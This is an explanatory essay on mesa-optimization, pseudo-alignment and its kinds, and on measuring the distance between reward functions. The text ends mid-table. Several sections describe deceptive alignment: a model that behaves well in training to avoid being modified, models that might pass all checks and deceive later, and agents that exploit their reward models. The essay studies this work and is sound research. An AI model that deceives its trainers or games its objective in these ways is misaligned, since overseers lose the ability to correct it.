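# Mixed and partial alignment in a single learned objective

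## Background: robust alignment, pseudo-alignment and its three kinds

Machine learning produces a model by search. Engineers choose a measure of success, called the *base objective*, and a training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its outputs, until the model scores well on that measure. Depending on the method, the base objective is a loss, which training lowers, or a reward, which training raises. Training can score the model only in the situations it presents, and those situations, together with how often each occurs, form the *training distribution*.

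Many trained models, such as image classifiers that map pictures to labels, do nothing that resembles pursuing a goal. But a model may also learn to run its own search, in which it compares possible plans, predicts where each would lead and acts on the one that scores best by some internal standard. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) named such a model a mesa-optimizer (they take "mesa" as the opposite of "meta") and its internal standard the mesa-objective, or *learned objective*.

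Nobody specifies the learned objective directly. Training selects models by their outputs, a point that Hubinger and colleagues put in two lines, on the simplifying assumption that the model acts optimally for its own objective:

$$\theta^* = \arg\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\,[O_{\text{base}}(\pi_\theta)], \qquad \pi_\theta = \arg\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\,[O_{\text{mesa}}(\pi \mid \theta)]$$

Here θ stands for the parameters and π for a way of acting. On the right, the model with parameters θ acts in whatever way scores highest on its learned objective. On the left, training picks the parameters whose resulting behaviour scores highest on the base objective. The learned objective does not appear on the left, so any learned objective that leads to good behaviour in training is sufficient.

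A toy case from the same paper shows that a model's outputs may reveal little about its objective. Pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and nothing else turns it on. The base objective rewards only the light. A model that maximizes button presses then behaves identically to one that maximizes light from the lamp, so training does not favor either.

### Robust alignment and pseudo-alignment

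In the paper's main illustration, an agent (a model that takes actions in an environment) learns to navigate mazes in which every door happens to be red. The base objective gives a reward of 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise. In these mazes, an objective that rewards reaching something red gives the same results. If the agent is then placed in mazes where the doors are blue and some red objects are not doors, it goes to the blue doors if it learned the first objective, and to the red objects, just as reliably, if it learned the second.

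Hubinger and colleagues call a model *robustly aligned* when its learned objective agrees with the base objective across distributions, for example in both the old and the new mazes. A model is *pseudo-aligned* when the two objectives agree on past training data but not robustly across possible later data, whether from testing, deployment or further training. The two objectives of a pseudo-aligned model must therefore disagree in some environment, although the model may never be run there.

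Alignment in this sense means agreement with the base objective, which may itself be a poor statement of what the designers want. The paper distinguishes outer alignment, which concerns the gap between the designers' intention and the base objective, from inner alignment, which concerns the gap between the base objective and the learned one. If the base objective is badly chosen, a robustly aligned model will still pursue the wrong goal. The definition also does not specify how many distributions the agreement must cover, or how close it must be, to count as "robust".

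### Policy, reward, return and regret

Stating what a divergence costs takes a few terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents learn from rewards. A *policy* is a rule that gives, for every situation, the action the agent takes or the probability of each action. A *reward function* assigns a number to each step, based on the state the agent was in, the action it took and the state that followed. The *return* is the sum of these rewards over a run, usually with later rewards counting for less; the expected return averages this sum over chance. *Regret* is the shortfall against the best that any policy could have done:

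$$G(\pi) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi') - V(\pi)$$

where V is the expected return. These are the definitions of Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, whose running example is a mouse that searches a maze for cheese. The cheese usually lies in the top-left corner.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose the mouse gets a reward of 1 for reaching the cheese and 0 otherwise, with no discount for delay, and its policy is to go to the corner. In training, the cheese is in the corner in 98 mazes out of 100. The policy's expected return is 0.98 and the best policy's is 1, so the regret is 0.02. After deployment, the cheese is in the corner in only 10 mazes out of 100, and in the other 90 it is never on the way there, so the same policy has a regret of 0.90.

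Regret is a property of a policy, and the cause can't be determined from a high value alone. A mouse that heads for the cheese but gets lost loses return, as does the corner-seeking mouse. Distinguishing the two cases requires looking at the mouse's objective.

### The three kinds

Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that no complete theory explains when a model ends up pseudo-aligned. They offer a basic classification of pseudo-alignment into three kinds and illustrate most of it with imaginary cleaning robots.

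*Proxy alignment* means that the model has learned to optimize a stand-in for the base objective. The paper begins with two special cases. In side-effect alignment, pursuing the learned objective directly increases the base objective in training. A robot that maximizes the number of times it has swept a dusty floor will leave the floor clean and score well. If it gets a way to scatter the dust back onto the floor, it will do so in order to sweep again.

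In instrumental alignment the causal arrow runs the other way: raising the base objective causes the learned objective to rise, so the model pursues the base objective as a means. The paper's robot maximizes the amount of dust in its vacuum cleaner. In training the easiest source of dust is the floor, and the robot cleans it. In deployment it comes across a potted plant and vacuums up the soil. (The paper's glossary words this definition slightly differently from its main text; the version given here is the one that fits the example.)

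Both cases fall under a more general pattern, which the paper shows as a causal graph. In this pattern, increasing some quantity X causes both the learned objective and the base objective to increase in training. If X is the learned objective itself, the result is side-effect alignment, and if X is the base objective, the result is instrumental alignment. X may also be a third quantity, as seems to be the case with the red doors. Walking up to a red door raises both the count of doors reached and the count of red things reached, and neither count causes the other.

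In *approximate alignment*, the learned objective and the base objective are nearly the same function. They differ slightly because the model has to represent the objective internally rather than having it programmed in. The paper gives a schematic example in which a neural network is given a base objective that it cannot represent perfectly, so even the best-aligned model of that design will have some error. Larger models should have less of this error, though Hubinger and colleagues suspect that greater capacity also makes a model more likely to become an optimizer.

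*Suboptimality alignment* covers models that behave well because of some defect or limitation in their own reasoning, such as limited computation, missing information or an unsound inference. For example, a robot whose learned objective is to minimize the total amount of stuff in existence will clean diligently if it wrongly believes that the dirt it cleans up vanishes. Once it corrects the mistake, it has no more reason to clean. The paper suggests that a second case may be more realistic. A simple strategy for the learned objective happens to serve the base objective too, but a complicated one does not, so the model behaves well until it has run long enough to find the complicated one. Suboptimality alignment does not include robustly aligned models that make harmful mistakes.

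The classification has gaps. In a follow-up post, *More variations on pseudo alignment*, Hubinger still relies on it but adds more types. In one, the model has a pointer to its own representation of the base objective, but that representation is an unreliable proxy. The post also treats deceptive alignment, in which a model pursues the base objective during training as a means to some other goal, as separate from the original three types.

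### Two meanings of "learned objective"

All these definitions speak of the objective that a model pursues, and researchers use that phrase in two senses.

Hubinger and colleagues count a system as an optimizer only if it searches through options internally and scores them by an objective explicitly represented within it. Its inputs and outputs alone do not determine whether it is an optimizer. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle very well but does not optimize for anything. The paper uses a separate term, the behavioural objective, for whatever a system's behaviour appears to optimize. Formally, it is the objective that perfect inverse reinforcement learning, the inference of a reward function from observed behaviour, would recover. Even a brick has a behavioural objective, though a trivial one. In a later post, *Clarifying inner alignment terminology*, Hubinger says that inner alignment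 concerns the internal objective and objective robustness concerns the behavioural one. On his account, inner alignment implies objective robustness, but a model that runs no search can have objective robustness without inner alignment.

Experimental work has mostly used the behavioural sense. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) study agents that keep their skills in a new setting but pursue the wrong goal. An agent trained in a video game where the coin always lies at the right-hand end of the level runs to the end and mostly ignores a coin placed elsewhere. Langosco and colleagues define the behavioural objective as the reward the agent appears to optimize, and they ask whether reward-seeking explains the agent's path through the environment better than a fixed, goalless policy would. They state that goal misgeneralization can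 occur without mesa-optimization and that their experiments do not demonstrate mesa-optimization.

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, loosen the notion further. They call a model's behaviour "consistent with a goal" in a given setting if one can view it as performing that task well there, without further tuning. The model needs no internal representation of the goal, and several goals may fit the same behaviour, as their gridworld experiments illustrate. In the training mazes, the red-door agent's behaviour is consistent with seeking doors and with seeking red things. On this definition neither is its true goal there, and only a change of setting separates them. On the internal reading, there may be a fact from the start about which goal the agent has, even if no behaviour in training reveals it.

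The best evidence that networks with internal objectives exist comes from Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes onto targets. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) reports an internal plan that causes the network's moves and improves when the network has more time to compute. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an agent that appears to plan by searching and evaluating, even in unusual levels where extra boxes appear or the agent itself is absent. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) makes the strongest claim, that the network is a real agentic mesa-optimizer with an identifiable planning process and a learned value function. However, although every step in the game slightly reduces the reward, the network does not mark longer paths with a weaker signal. Its preference for short paths is implicit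 in how the planning unfolds, so part of what it optimizes may not be represented as an explicit score, which does not fit neatly with the 2019 definition.

Language models are a harder case. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* that behaviour alone can mislead, because repeated failure may reflect a lack of ability and a system with a misaligned goal may behave well when that serves it. They trained probes, small classifiers that read information from a network's internal activity, on a language model as it navigated a grid. The probes recovered a rough map that included the goal's location, and the model's moves broadly fitted the map. This shows that the model had information about a goal, but not that it had an objective it used to rank plans.

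Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that behavioural tests or internal probes can measure goals objectively. Both methods need someone to fix the candidate goals in advance, and those goals can differ by a single clause. A mouse, for example, might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger. The objection is strongest against fine distinctions like these. It is weaker against coarser ones, since a test with a single blue door does much to show whether a system pursues "doors" or "red things".

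Much of the analysis of partial alignment doesn't need the internal reading. Whether a model serves the base objective in some situations and fails it in others, and how much regret results, are questions about behaviour. Proxy alignment can also be loosely defined by behaviour, since one can watch an agent go to red objects. But the distinction between side-effect and instrumental alignment depends on what the model pursues for its own sake, and approximate alignment presupposes an internal representation that can contain an error. Suboptimality alignment needs the internal reading most. Judged by behaviour, the robot that minimizes stuff is a cleaning robot whose goal suddenly changes. The claim that its goal stayed fixed while its understanding of the world improved requires separating the goal from that understanding. Claims about what would happen if a model searched harder for the same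 objective also need the internal reading.

These definitions leave two questions open. The first is whether one learned objective can fit several of the three kinds at once. The kinds rest on different things (a causal link in the environment, an error of representation, and a flaw in reasoning), but nothing in their wording makes them exclusive, and Hubinger's follow-up post already describes a proxy-aligned model that also lacks a piece of information. The second question is whether alignment comes in degrees and, if so, what those degrees measure. The definitions make the distinction between robust alignment and pseudo-alignment a yes or no, yet the mouse's regret was 0.02 in one set of mazes and 0.90 in another, and Hubinger and colleagues hope for measures of "the extent to which" a model is aligned.

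## Why one learned objective can fit several kinds at once

One learned objective can meet more than one of the three definitions because each describes a different aspect of the model. Proxy alignment concerns which quantity the model pursues. Approximate alignment concerns how closely the learned objective matches the base objective as a function, and why an error remains. Suboptimality alignment concerns why a model with the wrong goal still behaves well.

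Hubinger and colleagues allow for a mixture of kinds of proxy alignment. In their general causal pattern, the model raises some quantity X as a means to its own objective, as in instrumental alignment, and this also raises the base objective as a by-product, as in side-effect alignment.

### A cleaning robot that fits all three

The following robot is an invented example, and so is the test that goes with it. Neither comes from the 2019 paper.

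Suppose the base objective scores a cleaning robot by the share of the floor that is free of dust at the end of a short run. The robot's learned objective is a sum of two terms:

$$O_{\text{learned}} = \hat{C} + wD$$

Ĉ is the robot's internal version of cleanliness, D is the amount of dust in its container, and w is the weight on D. The network is too small to represent the base objective exactly, so Ĉ leaves out a narrow strip of floor along the walls, where little dust gathers in the training rooms. D became part of the learned objective because vacuuming the floor raised both quantities throughout training. The training rooms also contain potted plants, but the robot has not learned that its hose can lift soil. If it had, it would spend the run emptying the pots, and training would score it badly.

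In the paper's version of this story, the plant appears only in deployment. Here it must also be in the training rooms, because suboptimality alignment requires that the robot behave well in training because of some limitation in its own reasoning. If the training rooms had no plants, a robot with perfect knowledge would clean the floor just as well.

Changing one thing at a time while holding the rest fixed exposes each part of the misalignment. The table assumes that w is large enough for a good supply of dust to draw the robot away from the floor.

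| Part | What changes | What stays fixed | What the robot then does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy | The room now has an open ash bucket, which the robot knows how to empty | Objective and knowledge | It vacuums the ash and neglects the floor |
| Approximate | An exact measure of cleanliness replaces Ĉ | Room, dust term and knowledge | It starts to clean the strip along the walls |
| Suboptimality | The robot learns that its hose lifts soil | Room and objective | It vacuums the pots and neglects the floor |

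Fixing one fault leaves the others in place. A robot with an exact measure of cleanliness still goes for the ash, and a robot that has learned about soil still ignores the strip along the walls.

The test is hard to run because, although an experimenter can put a bucket in a room or show the robot how soil behaves, nobody can reliably swap one term of a network's objective for a better version. The nearest substitute is to train a larger network on the same data, but that network may learn a different objective altogether. The ash and soil cases also look alike to someone who watches only the robot's movements, since in both the robot leaves the floor and sucks up something else. The observer can tell them apart only by knowing whether the room changed or the robot's knowledge did. In deployment, both may change at once when a robot meets an unfamiliar object and learns from it.

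The robot ranks its plans by the sum of the two terms, so it has one objective rather than two goals, even though each term has its own fault. Its ignorance about soil is a gap in its knowledge, not a fault in either term, and affects how it pursues the sum.

On a stricter reading, approximate alignment requires the whole learned objective to be nearly the same function as the base objective. If w is large, the robot's objective has an accurate component but is not approximately aligned. The robot fully fits all three definitions only when the dust term is small, though even a small term can determine its behaviour when it searches hard for dust.

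### The three pairs

Removing one ingredient at a time leaves a robot that combines the other two faults.

Without the plants, and with full knowledge of what its hose can do, the robot is both proxy-aligned and approximately aligned. It pursues dust alongside cleanliness, and its version of cleanliness has a gap. The gap counts as approximate alignment because it is an error in representing the base objective. An error in representing dust would not count. For example, if the robot measured dust by the weight of its container, it would treat damp dust as extra dust. It would then have an inaccurate version of a proxy, which need not be close to the base objective.

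Without Ĉ, the robot's only objective is dust and it hasn't learned about the soil, so it is both proxy-aligned and suboptimality-aligned. This resembles the paper's case of a model that has found a simple, harmless strategy but not yet a complicated, harmful one. The two faults also reinforce each other. Since the robot fills its container only from the floor, its training record shows dust and cleanliness rising together, although every room offered a way to get one without the other. An engineer inspecting the record would see a strong link between the proxy and the base objective, partly because the robot had never tried that alternative.

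Without the dust term, the robot has only its incomplete measure of cleanliness. If pushing dust into the strip along the walls is quicker than vacuuming it, but the robot has not worked this out, then the robot is both approximately aligned and suboptimality-aligned. Once it discovers the shortcut, it cleans the middle of the floor and leaves the edges dirty, though its objective has not changed. The example has no separate proxy, so the objection about two bundled goals does not apply to this pair of kinds.

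There are some theoretical reasons to expect mixtures. Training usually improves a network by small local adjustments, and Hubinger and colleagues argue that a robustly aligned objective may be more complex than a proxy. A model that pursues a proxy has to predict how its actions affect the proxy, while one that pursues the base objective through that proxy also has to predict how the proxy affects the base objective. Hubinger and colleagues therefore expect models to become competent at proxies first and perhaps more robustly aligned later, which would allow intermediate stages where the objective is partly a proxy and partly robustly aligned.

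The blog post *(Non-deceptive) Suboptimality Alignment* gives a simpler reason. If a set of proxies predicts the base objective well throughout training, nothing in training pushes the model to drop them, even if the model also pursues the base objective itself. Its example is a robot vacuum cleaner whose objective is the sum of a proxy for a clean floor and two instrumental goals. The author calls the post a student's critical essay. Neither work measures how often mixtures occur.

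### Is every case a proxy case?

The same post claims that all pseudo-alignment results from proxy alignment, which would greatly simplify the classification. The reasoning is that a pseudo-aligned model does well in training even though its objective differs from the base objective, so its objective cannot be too far off unless the model is deceiving its trainers. On this view, suboptimality alignment is one way a proxy-aligned model can go wrong after training.

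The 2019 paper gives the claim some support. Hubinger and colleagues introduce their causal condition, a common X that raises both objectives, in the passage on proxy alignment, but word it as a requirement for pseudo-alignment in general.

Human evolution, like many familiar examples, can fit more than one kind. The paper uses it to illustrate proxies. Evolution selected for the spread of genes, and people came to care about food and mating, which served that end in the ancestral environment. The blog post classifies the same history as suboptimality alignment because people later gained new ways to satisfy those desires, such as contraception and unlimited sugary food, and these no longer serve the spread of genes.

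The robot that minimizes stuff, and cleans only because it thinks that dirt vanishes, does not fit. It believes that vacuuming both cleans the floor and reduces the amount of matter, so the causal condition holds in its beliefs. The condition fails in reality because vacuuming only moves dirt from the floor into a bag. No other X works either, because nothing an ordinary cleaning robot does changes how much matter exists, so its learned objective has the same value whatever it does.

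This robot is also a counterexample to a step in the post's argument. Good performance in training does not show that an objective is close to the base objective, because performance depends on both the objective and the model's beliefs. A false belief can compensate for an objective that is far from the base objective. The post already excludes deception, and it would have to exclude this kind of error too.

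A defender of the claim could count the condition as met whenever it holds in the model's beliefs. That would make the robot proxy-aligned, but it would blur a useful distinction. A proxy in the paper's sense stops working when the environment changes, as when the doors are blue, whereas the matter-minimizing robot stops cleaning when its belief changes, even if it never leaves the training room. A defender could also argue that the robot's true goal is for dirt to disappear from view, which really is a proxy for a clean floor. Showing the robot that the dirt is still in the bag would distinguish the two goals, because a robot that wants dirt out of view would carry on cleaning, while one that wants less matter would stop.

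Approximate alignment almost always meets the causal condition, but so does robust alignment, because if two objectives are identical, whatever raises one raises the other. The condition describes what lets a model do well in training. To distinguish a proxy from the training objective, one also has to know whether the model pursues a different quantity.

A deceptively aligned model serves the base objective so that training will not modify its own objective. Hubinger and colleagues call this a form of instrumental proxy alignment, so deception is less of an exception than the post assumes.

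The paper's toy case is a grid with a base objective of reaching corner A and a learned objective of reaching corner B. The agent makes five runs, and training can modify it only after the first two. If it goes to B during training, it is changed into an agent that goes to A, so it reaches B only once. If it goes to A twice, it avoids modification and can reach B in the remaining three runs. Satisfying the base objective early on therefore causes the learned objective to rise, although the two corners have nothing in common. This case has the causal link that the paper's definition of a proxy requires, but not the closeness between objectives that the post's argument requires.

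The claim fails as a universal rule, though it may cover most realistic cases. The example of the matter-minimizing robot works only if the robot has an odd goal and makes a convenient mistake. Hubinger and colleagues consider another example perhaps more realistic. In that example, the model has not yet found the complicated strategy, and the simple strategy really does serve both objectives, so the model can be proxy-aligned as well.

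The post finds more overlap partly because it defines suboptimality alignment more broadly. Under its definition, the model's objective differs from the base objective, but the model's strategy does well in training. Another strategy would serve the model's objective better and the base objective worse, but limits on the model's knowledge or available actions keep it from using that strategy. The model would switch if those limits were lifted.

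The inclusion of available actions matters. In the post's story, written with GPT-4, a city's traffic system is supposed to cut travel times but learns to reduce the number of vehicles queuing at red lights. When it gains control of digital road signs, it sends drivers on longer routes to keep the queues short. On the post's definition this is suboptimality alignment. The 2019 definition requires a defect in the model's own reasoning, and a system without road signs to control may be reasoning perfectly well. On that definition the traffic system is a plain proxy case. (The post's author concedes a weakness in the story, which is that continued feedback on travel times should correct the system.)

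### When a proxy is nearly the base objective

A proxy can be so good that the model almost never goes wrong. Such a proxy may be nearly the same function as the base objective, which is one part of the definition of approximate alignment. The other part is that the remaining error comes from representing the objective inside the model, and a proxy's error need not come from that. Whether the proxy counts as approximate alignment therefore depends on which part of the definition one stresses.

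An agent trained in mazes with red doors may learn to seek red things even though its network could have represented "door" perfectly well. If other red objects are extremely rare, it may err as rarely as an agent whose network can only represent doors roughly. More varied mazes would help the first agent but might do little for the second. A larger network trained on the same mazes would help the second agent but would not teach the first to prefer doors.

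The two origins are not always separate. Hubinger and colleagues describe proxies as a kind of pre-computation, in which training determines which quantities matter so that the model doesn't have to each time it acts. In their extreme example, a child who cared only about spreading its genes would learn not to stub its toe only by inferring that a stubbed toe slightly lowers its chances of reproducing twenty years later. A child who cares about pain directly doesn't need that inference. Proxies can also be shorter to encode. To pursue genetic fitness itself, early humans would have needed an inborn model of DNA, because nothing they saw or heard revealed that DNA existed.

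In these cases the model has a proxy because the base objective is difficult to represent or use. If the proxy is very accurate, its error arises from the limits of representation, and it seems to fit both definitions. An example might be a cleaning robot that checks every second patch of floor because checking every patch would take too much computation. The share of sampled patches that are clean is a different quantity from the share of the whole floor that is clean, but it approximates it. Human desires don't fit both definitions, since they now depart too far from genetic fitness to be nearly the same function.

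The cause of the error therefore distinguishes most accurate proxies from approximate alignment, but not proxies that exist because the exact objective requires too many resources. How often or how badly the model goes wrong cannot distinguish them, since errors from either cause can be the same size.

### The overlaps that Hubinger added

Hubinger's follow-up post, *More variations on pseudo alignment*, adds two types that cross the original boundaries.

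One is *corrigible pseudo-alignment*. The 2019 paper distinguishes two ways the base objective can enter a model. Training may adjust the learned objective until it matches the base objective, which the paper calls internalization. Or the model may learn about the base objective as a fact about the world, as it learns about doors or dust. Its own objective could then refer to that knowledge, so that the model pursues whatever it takes the base objective to be. Hubinger and colleagues had treated this second arrangement, corrigible alignment, mostly as a form of robust alignment. Hubinger now considers it unstable, because the reference has to be just right. When the reference leads to an unreliable proxy, the result is corrigible pseudo-alignment.

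A cleaning robot might aim at whatever its trainers reward and believe that they reward a floor on which an inspector sees no dirt. It is proxy-aligned, because a rug over the dirt would satisfy it. If it instead believed that they reward a slightly inaccurate version of the true score, its fault would look more like approximate alignment. The robot with the potted plants, which is suboptimality-aligned, behaves worse as it learns more, but this robot may behave better once it learns that its trainers also measure dirt under rugs. That depends on whether its objective follows the corrected belief or stays fixed on the old one.

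One commenter objected that "point to" is too vague to separate this arrangement from internalization. The commenter imagined a model stored as ten billion bits, where flipping a certain hundred would give it a very different goal but leave it just as capable. Could such a model have internalized the base objective, or must the hundred bits be a pointer? The example suggests that the size of the change needed to redirect a model can't distinguish the two cases, since an internalized objective might also be stored compactly. A more promising criterion would be whether the model's goal shifts when it learns something new about the base objective, though testing this requires reading the goal and the knowledge separately.

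The other addition, *suboptimality deceptive alignment*, explicitly belongs to two kinds at once. Hubinger describes a proxy-aligned model that would serve its own objective better by deceiving its trainers but has not yet worked this out. He had noted earlier, in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, that more time to think or more information about its situation could make such a model deceptive. In the later post he writes that the 2019 paper may have seriously understated the importance of suboptimality alignment, and especially of missing information.

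Hubinger worries that such a model can pass every check. Even if engineers could detect and remove all deceptive reasoning during training, this model would have none to detect, and the information that would make deception useful to it might arrive only in deployment. An adversary, such as a competing AI system, could also supply that information on purpose. He excludes from this concern models that don't care what happens after the present task, since deception would never benefit them however much they learned.

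A commenter disagreed about how dangerous this would be, arguing that people or other AI systems would continue to monitor a model after deployment, though probably less closely than in training. The commenter also argued that a system as competent as a human would already know about deception, and that a less competent one could not cause human extinction, except perhaps by unintentionally giving people the wrong values. A model that discovered deception late would probably be bad at it or try it first when little was at stake, and people would notice.

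Hubinger replied only to the point about knowledge. He wrote that a model might not know about deception, but it might also think that deception wouldn't work, believe that it was already fully aligned, or be unable to think about the subject because of how it was trained. The commenter accepted the distinction but made the same claim about models that have not yet worked out that deception is a good strategy. A further comment pointed to religious believers, who have similar evidence about the limits of their supposed creator and have not concluded that deceiving him would benefit them. The comparison is loose, but it gives some reason to doubt that general competence guarantees this conclusion. The exchange offers no evidence on whether people would catch the first attempts at deception.

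Another reader asked whether the new term meant a model that would plausibly become deceptive later, in which case "prone to deceptive alignment" would be a clearer name. A reply defined the term more narrowly: the model already has a misaligned objective, deception would already serve that objective better, and something is keeping the model from deceiving. This definition excludes a model that becomes deceptive only because further training changes its goal.

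On the narrower meaning, a model's classification can change while its objective stays the same. Before the model works out that deception would serve its objective, it is proxy-aligned and suboptimality-aligned. Afterwards it is deceptively aligned, which the 2019 paper counts as instrumental proxy alignment.

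## Measuring the distance between two objectives

If both the base objective and the learned objective are known, one can compare them directly as functions to see how far apart they are. Hubinger and colleagues suggest a scatter plot as one simple way to do this.

### A scatter plot of two rewards

The plot comes from *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, by Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018). They trained agents to play nine video games without access to the score. A person watched pairs of clips, each about 1.7 seconds long, and chose the better one. In most runs a program that knew the true score made the choices instead. A neural network called a reward model learned from these choices to predict reward, and the agent trained on its predictions. To check the reward model, Ibarz and colleagues plotted stretches of a trained agent's play as points, with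 the true reward on one axis and the predicted reward on the other.

They call the alignment perfect if all the points lie on a straight line, which means the two rewards differ only by a scale factor and a constant. Hubinger and colleagues describe a looser test, in which the learned reward only has to rise whenever the true reward does. This is enough when every action has a certain outcome, because then only the order of the outcomes matters. When outcomes depend on chance, two rewards can pass the test and still favor different actions. Suppose the learned reward is the square of the true reward, and the model must choose between a certain true reward of 0.6 and an even chance of 1 or 0. The certain option has the higher expected true reward, 0.6 to 0.5, but the gamble has the higher expected learned reward, 0.5 to 0.36.

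In the driving game Enduro, the points lay close to a line whether a person or the program had made the choices. In Q\*bert, where the player covers tiles, the model trained on human choices often missed the difference between covering one tile and covering two. The error was visible over 25 steps of play but mattered little over 1,000. In Montezuma's Revenge, the model trained on human choices matched the score poorly, partly because the person penalized deaths and the game does not.

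The plot shows only the play used to make it. When Ibarz and colleagues froze the reward models from successful runs and trained new agents on them from scratch, the agents in three games found loopholes that raised the predicted reward while the true score collapsed. This happened even in Montezuma's Revenge, where the program's choices had produced a well-aligned reward model.

A reward model is a separate network that trains the agent, so it is not quite a learned objective in the 2019 paper's sense of a goal inside the agent. The comparison between two functions works the same way in both cases.

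### The largest error limits the regret

Let U(o) be the value that the base objective gives to an outcome o, and L(o) the value that the learned objective gives it. Suppose the two never differ by more than e on any outcome. The model picks the outcome $o_L$ that scores highest on L, while the best outcome for the base objective is $o_U$. Then

$$U(o_L) \;\ge\; L(o_L) - e \;\ge\; L(o_U) - e \;\ge\; U(o_U) - 2e$$

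The first and last steps use the limit on the error. The middle step holds because the model picked $o_L$, so $o_L$ scores at least as high as $o_U$ under L. Optimizing the learned objective instead of the base objective therefore lowers the score on the base objective by at most 2e.

This bound is the best possible. If the base values of two outcomes are 1 and 0.8 and the learned objective gives both 0.9, then e is 0.1, and a model that picks the second outcome loses 0.2.

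The argument also covers choices between gambles, because if two objectives differ by at most e on every outcome, their expected values for any gamble also differ by at most e. Over many steps, however, the errors add up. If each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ below 1, an error of e per step can lower the discounted return by up to 2e/(1 − γ), which is 200e when γ = 0.99.

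### Why a small average error gives no such limit

The error reported in training is usually an average over the training situations, not the largest error across all possible situations. The following invented example has four outcomes, and the fourth is very rare in training.

| Outcome | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency in training | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.001 |
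| Base objective | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Objective A | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Objective B | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 5 |

Objective A is wrong by 0.1 about the first outcome, which gives an average error of 0.333 × 0.1, or about 0.033. Objective B is wrong by 5 about the fourth, which gives 0.001 × 5, or 0.005. By this measure, B is more than six times closer to the base objective. But if a model can choose freely among the outcomes, pursuing A leads it to pick the first, for a regret of 0. Pursuing B leads it to pick the fourth, for a regret of 1, the worst possible.

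The earlier bound still holds. A's largest error is 0.1, so its regret cannot exceed 0.2. B's largest error is 5, which gives a bound of 10. That bound is uninformative because no choice here can lose more than 1.

If the average error is δ, the error on an outcome that occurs with frequency p can be at most δ/p. For the fourth outcome under objective B, this limit is 0.005/0.001 = 5, which equals its actual error. If an outcome never occurs in training, the average error sets no limit on the error for that outcome.

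Squaring the errors before averaging gives large mistakes more weight, and here it reverses the order, with 0.0033 for A and 0.025 for B. Squaring does not solve the problem, because an objective C that is the same as B but values the fourth outcome at 1.1 has an average squared error of only 0.0012. A model that pursues C still picks the fourth outcome and has a regret of 1.

### Differences that do not matter

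A raw distance can also be large between two objectives that lead to the same choice in every case. For example, doubling every base value gives (2, 1.6, 0.4, 0), which is off by as much as 1. A worse problem is that the distance can be tiny between objectives that rank every pair of policies in opposite ways. As Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) point out in *STARC*, multiplying a reward function by a small enough number makes the distance between the result and its negative as small as one likes.

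Tasks with many steps allow another harmless difference, *potential shaping*. It starts from any function Φ that gives each state a number, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′. Over an endless run, these additions cancel:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\big[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = -\Phi(s_0)$$

The remaining term depends only on the starting state, which the policy doesn't control. For example, one could give the mouse in the maze a small bonus for each step towards the cheese and a matching penalty for each step away. This changes the reward for almost every move but leaves the best route the same. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that any added term other than shaping changes the best policies for some reward in some environment.

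Researchers have therefore built distances that first remove harmless differences, then put both objectives on a common scale and measure what is left.

### EPIC

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) proposed the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC) in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*. Researchers usually evaluated a learned reward by training a policy on it and watching what the policy did, which can mislead. Suppose users prefer state A to B and B to C, while the learned reward ranks A first but puts C above B. The agent goes to A either way, so the mistake shows only if A becomes unreachable.

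EPIC's first stage removes shaping by replacing each reward function R with a standard version:

$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big]$$

Here S and S′ are states and A is an action, all drawn independently from distributions that the user chooses. Shaping that raises the reward for arriving in s′ lowers the reward for leaving s′ by a matching amount, so the first term in the brackets cancels the change. The second term does the same for s, and the third removes any constant. Two rewards that differ only by shaping therefore have the same standard version.

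The second stage takes the correlation ρ between the two standard versions over a *coverage distribution*, a chosen spread of transitions from one state to the next:

$$D_{\text{EPIC}}(R_1,R_2) = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho\big(C(R_1),\,C(R_2)\big)}{2}}$$

EPIC removes shaping from two rewards and then measures their correlation, which is how closely a scatter plot of one against the other follows a rising straight line. Correlation ignores scale, so doubling a reward doesn't change the distance. The distance is 0 when the correlation is perfectly positive and 1 when it is perfectly negative.

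In one of Gleave and colleagues' examples, two rewards on a small grid have the same best policy as long as every move works. If the agent sometimes slips, the best policy for one reward takes a detour around a cliff, and the best policy for the other does not. Watching a trained agent that never slips would reveal no difference between the rewards, even though the EPIC distance between them is 0.27.

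Gleave and colleagues also proved that a small distance limits the regret of a policy that is optimal for the wrong reward:

$$\text{regret} \;\le\; \frac{16K\,\lVert R_1\rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\; D_{\text{EPIC}}(R_1,R_2)$$

Regret is measured under $R_1$, and $\lVert R_1\rVert_2$ measures the overall size of that reward. K depends on how well the coverage distribution matches the transitions that the two optimal policies make. If either policy often makes a transition that is rare in the coverage distribution, K must be large, much as δ/p is large for a rare outcome. With uniform coverage, K can be as high as the number of states squared times the number of actions, which is 40,000 in a maze with 100 squares and four moves. With a factor that large, the bound may exceed the most regret any policy could incur.

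The four-outcome example shows how much coverage matters. It has only one step, so there is no shaping to remove and only EPIC's correlation stage applies.

| | Objective A | Objective B | Objective C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value given to the fourth outcome | 0 | 5 | 1.1 |
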